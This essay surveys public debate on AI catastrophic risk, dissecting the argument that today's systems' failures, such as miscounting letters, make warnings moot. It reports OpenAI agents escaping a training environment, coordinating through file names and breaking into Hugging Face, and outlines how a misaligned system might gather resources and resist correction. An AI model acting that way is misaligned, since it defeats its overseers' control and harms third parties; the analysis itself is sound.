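# Public debate on AI risk and the argument from the limits of today's systems

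## What the dispute is about

The argument from present-day limitations holds that people can set aside warnings of severe danger from artificial intelligence (AI) because of what AI systems cannot do now. It appears in newspaper columns, policy papers and, quite often, jokes. A fairly pure example is *Relax, humans! Here’s why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*, a November 2025 column in the British newspaper *The Independent* by Margolis, a technology writer for thirty years. The column replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that forecasts human extinction if anyone builds an AI much more able than people. Margolis had asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT how many blades of grass there are on a football pitch, and it answered 140 billion. Five rival chatbots gave figures from about 250 million to 5 billion. When Margolis asked ChatGPT again, it gave a range of 150 million to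 500 million or more. Margolis, using a calculator and a turf supplier's website, got 1.4 to 2.1 billion. Margolis concluded that belief in machines taking over the world could wait until AI gave consistent answers about the grass.

The mistake is real but a little smaller than it looks. Margolis notes that the supplier's figure of 200,000 blades per square metre is a maximum, so some of the low answers may be reasonable, and only the 140 billion is plainly absurd. It is less clear how the grass example bears on the book, which is about machines that nobody has built yet.

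The argument from the limits of today's systems appeared again in September 2026. A content creator known as Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode keeps saying, through several rounds of spelling the word aloud, that "seventeen" contains three e's. The word contains four. The news that month was full of AI researchers who thought their own technology might kill everyone, and The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT’s struggle to spell ‘Seventeen’* (2026) presented the clip as a glimmer of hope.

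### Models, chatbots and agents

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, and no programmer writes out its rules. It is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called "weights". In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, as judged by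 human graders or by an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

Training a larger model takes more weights, more text and more computing power. A model can also get better without getting larger, through improved post-training or extra computing time when it answers a question. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 a growing share of the gains came from these two methods. Reasoning models use the extra computing time to write out intermediate steps before answering. As an example of how models have improved, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at problems such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then one more, while GPT-4 succeeded. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models.

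An AI model is different from the product people use. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software, and users often cannot tell which model is answering. In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT describes itself as running on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest model. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reported an OpenAI employee's correction that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. Landymore fairly complains that few customers could be expected to know this, but the clip was still poor evidence about the best AI of September 2026.

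A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. To make an agent, developers connect the same kind of model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the means to run programs. The user sets a goal, and the agent plans a step, carries it out, takes in the result and moves on to the next. As Singal describes in *Will AI Kill You?*, many programmers now mainly supervise agents that write programs instead of writing them themselves, and those agents can start further agents. This saves labour, but it also means that a bad step can take effect before anyone has looked at it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a training environment in which OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, coordinated through file names, and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face.

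Researchers track progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models. By late 2025 leading models scored above 80% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions and above 90% on another of undergraduate examinations. Such scores can overstate what a model can do, because the questions sometimes leak into its training text and real work is messier than an examination. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and practical usefulness the "evaluation gap".

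### What AI can do as of December 2026

The grass column's picture of AI is out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, widely considered the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, which describes it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has solved since September. Another is the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published one solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster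 of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

Even careful summaries of AI's limits have quickly become outdated. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do. The list included solving mathematical problems that require novel insight, but that entry was out of date in less than a year.

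None of this makes AI good at everything. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for uneven ability, when a system is strong at some hard tasks and weak at some easy ones. A technology that proves the Riemann hypothesis in one product and miscounts the letters of a word in another is an extreme example. It is also unclear how far skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open the possibility that models could settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

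### The worry

In this dispute, "AI risk" means the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The argument is not about other harms, such as job losses, scams and bad medical advice. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of the AI.

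The second route is the more contested. In rough outline, the worry is about what would happen if developers built systems more able than people at nearly everything, including planning and AI research. Companies will want these systems to pursue goals, because that makes them useful. But training instils goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that looks right, so a system may end up with an aim that matched the intended one only during training. In one small experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a very able system with the wrong aim would tend to gather resources and resist correction by people less able than itself. No one has a reliable method of preventing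 this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the reasoning in three steps: superhuman systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and such systems could then take control of the future away from humans.

Every step of that concerns systems that do not exist yet, and the people who give the warnings mostly say so. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, but he also called the danger from current models "small", according to *DI tyrėjas*, a news report by the Lithuanian site Diena.lt. Such estimates are nicknamed "p(doom)", and they vary widely. Among those that Axios collected, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, a chance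 well below that of nuclear holocaust. The figures do not all measure the same thing, since some refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to today's AI, gives 10 to 20% but adds that any such number is a wild guess.

The worry predates today's chatbots. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines could outthink people in practically every field. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that the long-term effects of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it at all. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares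 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alarm spread well beyond the field. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the reaction as odd because Coxon's claims were not new.

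### Two kinds of sceptic

People reject warnings about AI risk on at least two grounds, and treating the two as one makes the debate worse. Capability sceptics doubt that AI is, or will soon be, as capable as its makers say, while risk sceptics doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, however capable it becomes.

*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a TechCentral.ie columnist's reply to Coxon, presents capability scepticism in its strongest form. It argues that a language model has no mind, no memory and no picture of the world, so it cannot decide to wipe anyone out. The Brookings commentary, from July 2025, is more measured. It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board. It lists the weaknesses behind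 that doubt, including long-term planning, and concludes that there is plenty of time. But it also grants that a superintelligent system with badly specified goals would be extremely dangerous, so its scepticism is about capability and hardly extends to long-run risk.

Capability sceptics can still think that AI is harmful. The TechCentral.ie columnist worries about autonomous weapons and wrecked livelihoods, and blames the people who use the technology. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport similarly blames the companies for the damage caused by reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence, which he does not expect to arrive.

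A person can doubt that AI is dangerous without relying on the mistakes of today's systems. Grace's essay assumes superhuman AI for the sake of argument and looks for gaps in the rest of the case for risk. For example, a system might work competently at making a supermarket chain profitable without any drive to seize whatever would make it more profitable. Or training might instil human values about as well as it already teaches models what faces look like, and the remaining error could be small enough to live with. Grace presents these as gaps that someone may yet fill, not as refutations. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has moved in this direction. In an open letter to Alexander in September 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *哈佛大学心理学家*, Pinker admitted underestimating language models but still held that talk of extinction is overblown, because it confuses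 intelligence with a desire to dominate. Pinker worries more about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unchecked agents. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, replied that Pinker had doubted further progress at one generation of models after another.

That quarrel goes back at least to 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined the two of them and several others in an email exchange about GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson observed that one camp was more impressed by the model's blunders and the other by its abilities. Both are relevant to how capable AI is, but they have much less bearing on Grace's objections, which would stand even if chatbots stopped miscounting letters and which the Riemann proof does not affect either. Margolis's column starts with a doubt about capability and ends with a doubt about catastrophe, and connects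 them only through the grass.

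## The argument and its premises

The argument from present-day limitations needs four premises to reach a conclusion about whether AI could end the world. In these premises, X stands for some ability, such as counting, planning or keeping to the facts.

1. Today's AI systems fail at X.
2. An AI system would need X to cause a catastrophe.
3. AI will not acquire X within the period that matters.
4. Until AI acquires X, there is nothing useful to do about the danger.

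If all four premises hold, people can set the warnings aside. The first three together imply that AI will cause no catastrophe within the period, and the fourth is needed to get from that forecast to advice about the warnings. Writers usually discuss premise 1 at length and leave readers to fill in the others.

The argument also works only if X is the same ability throughout. If X is counting letters, premise 1 is true of ChatGPT's voice mode, but premise 2 becomes the claim that a system has to count letters correctly before it can help anyone make a pathogen, which nobody believes. If X is carrying out a plan over many months, premise 2 is much more plausible, at least for the scenario in which people lose control of an AI, but the "seventeen" video is no longer evidence for premise 1, because it did not test planning. Someone could argue that the failure to count letters is a symptom of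 an inability to plan. That may be right in some cases, but it needs a separate argument, which the jokes don't include.

### Not now, not soon, never

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which people use in three versions of different strength. The weakest is that AI lacks X now. This repeats premise 1 and supports only the conclusion that today's systems will not cause a catastrophe. Many of the people who give the warnings, including Hubinger, would agree, so this version is easy to defend but leaves little to argue about.

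A stronger reading is that AI will not acquire X soon. This is a forecast, and a list of failures cannot establish it without an estimate of how fast the failures are disappearing. The meaning of "soon" also matters. If safeguards took ten years to prepare and X arrived in eight, a sceptic who had said "not within five years" would be right, but the safeguards would still come too late.

The strongest reading is that AI will never acquire X. If that is true, premise 4 is unnecessary, because there is nothing to prepare for. But this reading needs a reason why no machine could ever have X, and a wrong answer from a current system cannot provide one. For example, GPT-3's trouble with the trophies looked just like a permanent limit until GPT-4 came out.

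The word "AI" is also ambiguous, since it can mean today's language models or the systems that come after them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One replied that the current approach does not lead to general AI, and another that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about large language models. Both could be right, because even a proof that language models can never plan would not settle what their successors can do.

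Public arguments often shift from one reading to another. The TechCentral.ie column could leave a reader with any of three conclusions. The columnist begins by asking how "today's AI technology" could end humanity. A little later, the columnist claims that AI "cannot" decide to wipe out humanity, specifying that "AI" means large language models but giving no date. Near the end, the columnist allows that some AI in some lab might be an existential threat, since anything is possible.

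Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* makes a smaller leap from today's limits to its conclusion. Written by a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, it lists what frontier models still fail at: consistent reasoning, long-term planning, factual consistency and reliable work on material unlike their training data. These failures are much better premises for the argument than mistakes in letter counting. The article concludes that AI is unlikely to conquer anyone "anytime soon", but it doesn't estimate how quickly the failures are going away, and the word "still" suggests that they might.

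An essay on the site Savage Minds goes further, moving from the claim that present AI is not intelligent at all to the suspicion that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The reason it gives is that people cannot even agree on what intelligence is. This is a weak reason, because whether a system can break into a power company does not depend on how people define the word.

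The most careful version of the argument is an academic paper, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Its target is the "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than human engineers at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. El Louadi observes that sixty years later nobody has seen this happen. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, human researchers thought of every major new design of 2023 to 2025, and performance rose along smooth curves as computing power grew. El Louadi concludes that people should become more sceptical about near-term catastrophe.

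The limits of today's systems should change an estimate of the risk a little, depending on what the worried side expected to see by now. Good's loop starts only when a machine outdoes human engineers. Both sides would have predicted that weaker machines would not start it, so the fact that they haven't does little to settle the disagreement. The smooth curves are better evidence, because they suggest that trouble would not come without warning. El Louadi also reports that the yearly gain on MMLU, a large set of examination questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems, because scores were close to the maximum by then.

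El Louadi is also one of the few writers to state premise 4, complaining that policymakers are devoting attention and money to rules that nobody can design until the threatening system exists. Yet El Louadi's own table of risks places misaligned superintelligence five to ten or more years away, which many people would call soon.

### Arguments that often accompany it

Several other arguments appear in the same articles and are easy to mistake for parts of this one, but none of them depends on premise 1.

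The most popular explanation for the warnings is that they are marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could kill everyone. *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) calls this "doom-bragging". The column was prompted by a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which warned investors of existential risks to humanity. It also suggests that Anthropic may have included the warning because its chief executive had already talked about such risks in public, so leaving them out would have looked odd.

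A motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. Serazio accepts this, and holds that the risks can be real while the warnings also help sales. The marketing argument can justify giving less weight to a company's word, but it has less force against Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. A writer at Talking Points Memo who is critical of the AI companies complained that left-leaning critics had reflexively rejected Coxon's warning because doing so suited what they already believed about the industry.

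Another argument is that the warnings distract from present harms. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball quotes the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would miss where the power lies today. This claim is about attention, so it could be true even if a catastrophe were certain. The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the claim lacks empirical support, and researchers have also tested it by experiment.

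Pinker argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. This argument is about motives, so it applies to a flawless system as much as to a clumsy one. The usual reply is that a system doesn't need this wish to pose a risk, only a goal that more resources would help it achieve.

Another premise is that AI has physical limits. The Live Science author notes that AI depends on electricity, cooling, scarce chips and technicians, and that in most scenarios the machine stops when someone cuts the power. An AI clever enough to be a threat might also understand that destroying the industry it runs on would be self-defeating. The Los Angeles Times columnist cites Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who studied with colleagues how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction but found that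 anyone attempting it would have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

This is a serious argument against extinction but a much weaker one against catastrophes that leave survivors. It also depends partly on what AI can do, since a more capable system would find more ways around the obstacles. The Live Science author limits the point about dependence on people to the foreseeable future.

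### What the sceptical essays rest on

Some recent sceptical writing hardly uses the four premises. The Los Angeles Times column is mainly about responsibility. Its author argues that the bots in the news never escaped human control in any interesting sense, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in other cases managers had left systems to run unattended. The author concludes that we should worry about the people rather than the bots.

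That moves the blame to people without obviously reducing the danger. The columnist's last example is the American bombing of a primary school in Iran, which killed as many as 180 people after the military relied on AI to identify the target. If people can be that careless with a targeting tool, it is not very reassuring that they will also be in charge of more powerful AI.

Ball's essay in Prospect is about who gets to define the debate. Ball thinks the AI industry has trained journalists and politicians to treat its builders as the only experts. He also argues that AGI is an arbitrary collection of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful, with empathy left out. This comes close to premise 1, since it lists things AI lacks. But empathy is a poor choice of X for premise 2, because a very able system without empathy does not sound safer than one with it.

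Writing in the news outlet Zeteo opposite an essay by Soares, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx also starts from distrust. Marx compares the takeover story to a science fiction blockbuster and doubts that the industry is the most trustworthy guide to where its technology is heading.

The table sorts the essays whose authors also describe the dangers they do accept.

| Text | Main ground for doubt | Reading of premise 3 | Danger the author accepts |
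|---|---|---|---|
| Live Science | Failures at reasoning, planning and consistency | Not soon | Cyberattacks, and narrow systems with access to infrastructure |
| Savage Minds | Errors and invented facts | Not now, then perhaps never | Catastrophe from unintelligent systems that make important decisions |
| TechCentral.ie | No mind, no memory, no model of the world | Moves between all three | Autonomous weapons and easier design of other weapons |
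| El Louadi | No self-improvement observed | Not soon | Job losses, bias and concentrated power |
| Los Angeles Times | Humans are responsible for what AI does | None | Careless developers and military mistakes |
| Prospect | The industry sets the terms of debate | None | Misuse by malign actors and corporate power |

The last column is awkward for the argument from present-day limitations. The Savage Minds author lists more failures than anyone else, from fabricated legal cases to botched surgery, and concludes that AI will cause a catastrophe because it is stupid. The author also treats the escape of OpenAI's agents as proof that they could not follow basic instructions. The Live Science author, too, worries most about incomplete intelligences with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure. Both writers doubt superintelligence but are quite worried about AI. They assert premise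 1 and, in effect, deny premise 2.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* has a similar structure, although its two authors have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of doom. They see little sign that AI agents act of their own volition, but write that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

### Marcus and Kaplan

Gary Marcus doubts AI's capabilities but is not a risk sceptic, so doubts about capability and doubts about risk are separate attitudes. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is among the best-known critics of the AI industry's claims. Futurism reported that in 2026 he was still arguing that AI is not coming for anyone's job anytime soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied to Coxon's television appearance two days after Coxon's original posts. Marcus wrote that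 machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be anytime soon, and that superintelligence does not exist yet but presumably will eventually. He therefore accepts the "not soon" reading of premise 3 and openly rejects "never".

Marcus's doubt about extinction rests partly on a point unrelated to chatbots' mistakes. Even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill everyone, and Marcus has never seen anyone worried about extinction explain that step well. This complaint has merit. Marcus also blames the warnings themselves, on the theory that each one brings the leading companies more investment.

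Marcus still worries about AI risk. In June 2023, Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reported that Marcus was not especially concerned about extinction "at least for now". By May 2025, Marcus thought that some catastrophe was likely and extinction vanishingly unlikely. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus attributed the rise to Elon Musk. Musk had just released the chatbot Grok 4 and had said that even if AI turned out badly, it would be good to be alive to see it. Musk's company could not stop Grok from producing antisemitic abuse. Marcus wrote that doing the world serious harm would take, among other things, a reckless person with global reach and an AI with a lot of power and poor controls, though the AI would not necessarily have to be very smart.

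In September 2026, Marcus thought that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon, but he called Coxon's account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)" in a passage that Talking Points Memo quoted. In October, he warned that AI will cost human lives and that the industry's self-regulation is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). So Marcus accepts premise 1, accepts premise 3 for the near term, rejects premise 2 for anything short of extinction, and rejects premise 4 altogether.

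Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, holds nearly the reverse position. Kaplan has argued that AGI, or something like it, may already exist. Yet in a September 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Kaplan called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that is popular because of films, and put it on a par with the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow. Kaplan does think AI products can do a lot of damage, just as a poorly tested toy can choke a child, but denies that they have intentions or goals of their own.

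Kaplan's account of the Hugging Face break-in follows from this. On this account, the thousand agents were one program running a thousand times in parallel, OpenAI had turned off the safety controls to test the models, as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens, and the test environment was badly built. Kaplan calls this incompetence and negligence. The account is persuasive about who was at fault but less reassuring about the future, since OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim. The comparison with aliens is also weaker than it sounds, because people are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and nothing comparable in bringing aliens here. Kaplan also counts biological warfare among the real existential risks, and people might use AI for that.

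Kaplan's case never touches premise 1. A model that stopped making mistakes tomorrow would answer many of Marcus's doubts and none of Kaplan's.

### Where public figures disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, is a larger study of the reasoning behind such positions. It analysed 491 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many prominent people in AI. The researchers used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and then to split the reasoning into conclusions and premises. Two models worked independently, and a third compared their results and made the final decision.

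Each premise went into one of five categories: a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models also added premises that speakers had relied on without stating, and 76% of the conclusions needed at least one of these.

Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker, and had the models check whether one person could consistently hold both. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. For those pairs, the models looked for the premises that clashed, and then for the "root" clashes, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

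About 39% of the root clashes would have been over current facts if disagreement had fallen evenly across everything the speakers said, but only 19% were. Clashes over values were also less common than expected. Forecasts made up 26% of the root clashes against an expected 11%, and claims about cause and effect made up 40% against an expected 29%. So these speakers argued mostly about what will happen and what would follow from it, which are the subjects of premises 2 and 3, rather than about what AI can do today, which is the subject of premise 1.

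The study also grouped arguments that rely on the same mechanism. Ten speakers on the optimistic side argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is premise 3 in its "not soon" form. Eight said the danger comes from human misuse, as the Los Angeles Times columnist does. Five argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals, and only two cited physical and infrastructural limits to a fast takeover.

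These numbers warrant caution. Podcast guests who talk for three hours are not typical of the public debate, and a description of "current" AI from 2019 can be paired with one from 2025. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later step, in which the models identified who disagreed with whom about what.

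The method is most useful for comparing LeCun and Yampolskiy. They are about as far apart on AI risk as public figures get, but they agree on the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects machines to become smarter in small steps, first reaching something like a cat's intelligence, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. This is a milder version of premise 4, in which early work has some use but there will be plenty of chances later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses a similar argument, called "Checkpoints for Intervention", and does not find it a compelling reason to give the risk less priority.

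Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the historical pattern of answering each dangerous invention with a countermeasure applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

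## What a visible failure shows about a system

Premise 1 is that today's AI systems fail at some ability X. The evidence is usually a visible failure, meaning an error that ordinary people can see and understand, such as a wrong letter count or an invented source. A genuine screenshot of such an error proves that a particular product gave a particular wrong answer at least once. Premise 1 is a much broader claim and needs further support.

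### Performance and capability

Performance is what a system did in one trial, and capability is what it can do under good conditions. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Psychologists who study babies and animals learned long ago to distinguish performance from capability. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare machines with humans should do the same.

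Babies drop their favourite toys without any sign of worrying about gravity, but they may know that unsupported objects fall and drop things only because they have poor control of their hands. To test this, researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and teach it American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This result made it much more reasonable to think that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

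Firestone found both patterns in image-recognition programs. One program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "none of these", gave a meaningless pattern of bars the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Another failure held up under closer examination. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million.

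The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), who had early access to GPT-3, made a similar point when he wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. This process is called sampling, and it means the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Besides bad luck in sampling, Gwern blamed most of GPT-3's failures on badly written prompts, too little room for text, and the way the software encodes words.

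In one of Gwern's examples, Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but they asked them through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, which solved half of them. That is a large correction, though GPT-3 still failed the other half.

Taken strictly, Gwern's rule would make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt and a defender can always blame the one that failed. The chimpanzee experiment suggests, more sensibly, that repeated failure under fair conditions makes it likely, though not certain, that the ability is missing.

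### Why "strawberry" was hard

In 2024, chatbots became a popular joke for counting two r's in "strawberry", which has three. The usual explanation starts with the tokenizer, software that cuts text into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number before the model receives it. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, gives "st", "raw" and "berry" as one way of cutting the word. For each token, the model then looks up a long list of values that were adjusted during training. This procedure doesn't specify which letters the token contains. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a model that lacks this information about the first token will have the count wrong from the start. The task is a bit like asking someone who has only heard English, and never read it, how many r's a word has.

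The right answer is still possible in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the times it occurs in each token. If #r means "the number of r's in", then

#r("strawberry") = #r("st") + #r("raw") + #r("berry") = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

The list of tokens is finite, so a model could learn how many of each letter every token contains and add up the counts. It probably gets little practice at this, since hardly any text on the internet mentions how many r's are in "berry".

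Researchers disagree about how much tokens contribute to errors in counting letters. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes experiments that changed how words were split, including into single letters. None of these changes helped every model, and the paper rejects the popular explanation that tokens cause the errors. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), models could recognise the letters in a word but not count them, and most failed when a letter appeared more than twice, as the r in "strawberry" does.

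More recent evidence partly revives the token explanation. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight downloadable models several tasks about characters, such as finding the length of a string, using both English words and random strings of the same length. The random strings should be harder if unfamiliar text is the problem, but easier if tokens are, because tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for English), which exposes more of the individual letters. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. So tokens seem to be part of the cause, and weakness at keeping a tally is probably another.

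GPT-4's failure to count the r's in "strawberry" was partly a failure to use abilities it already had. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) suggests asking the chatbot to list the word's letters in order, and then asking how many r's are in the list. GPT-4 got this right, so it could spell the word and count to three, but it did not combine the two abilities in a quick answer. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview answered the original question correctly after about 22 seconds.

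The error showed that a model can write fluent English without reliable access to the spelling of its own words, and that it can be wrong about spelling without any sign of doubt. It showed very little about whether the model could plan or do mathematics. The mistake is funny largely because a person who made it would probably be hopeless at harder things too, but that inference does not apply to a system that takes in text as numbered chunks.

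Today's models are much better at counting the r's in "strawberry", partly because the question is famous. In August 2025 the blogger minimaxir (2025) asked a range of models the question 100 times each, and all except Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly every time. Most also counted the b's in "blueberry" correctly every time, but GPT-5 Chat often counted three instead of two. Minimaxir suspected that companies had added the "strawberry" question to their training data, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports evidence of this. But Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry" after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

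On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could count the r's in "strawberry" "at long last". Users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three. When TechRadar's reporter asked GPT-5.5 about that word, it answered two (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass*, 2026). But some of the improvement goes beyond memorising an answer. Larni and colleagues tested three sizes of the same model family on string length, and accuracy rose from 70% for the smallest to 88% and then 96%.

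If X is "counting letters in one quick reply", premise 1 was true of most models in 2024 and is still true of some products. If X is just "counting letters", the premise is false of any good model that spells the word out first or writes a one-line program to count the letters.

### Which model, what conditions, how many times

Three questions help in judging any reported failure: which model was it and how old, did it have the time, tools and instructions it needed, and does the failure recur over many trials? A riddle from early 2026 is a good example because so many people tested it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. All four said to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

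It can be hard to tell which model produced an answer. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks selected four GPT models in ChatGPT and got the same wrong answer from each, word for word. Chorrocks inferred that one system had produced all four replies, which is hard to confirm from outside but much more plausible than a coincidence. If so, reporting the replies as failures of four models would count one failure four times.

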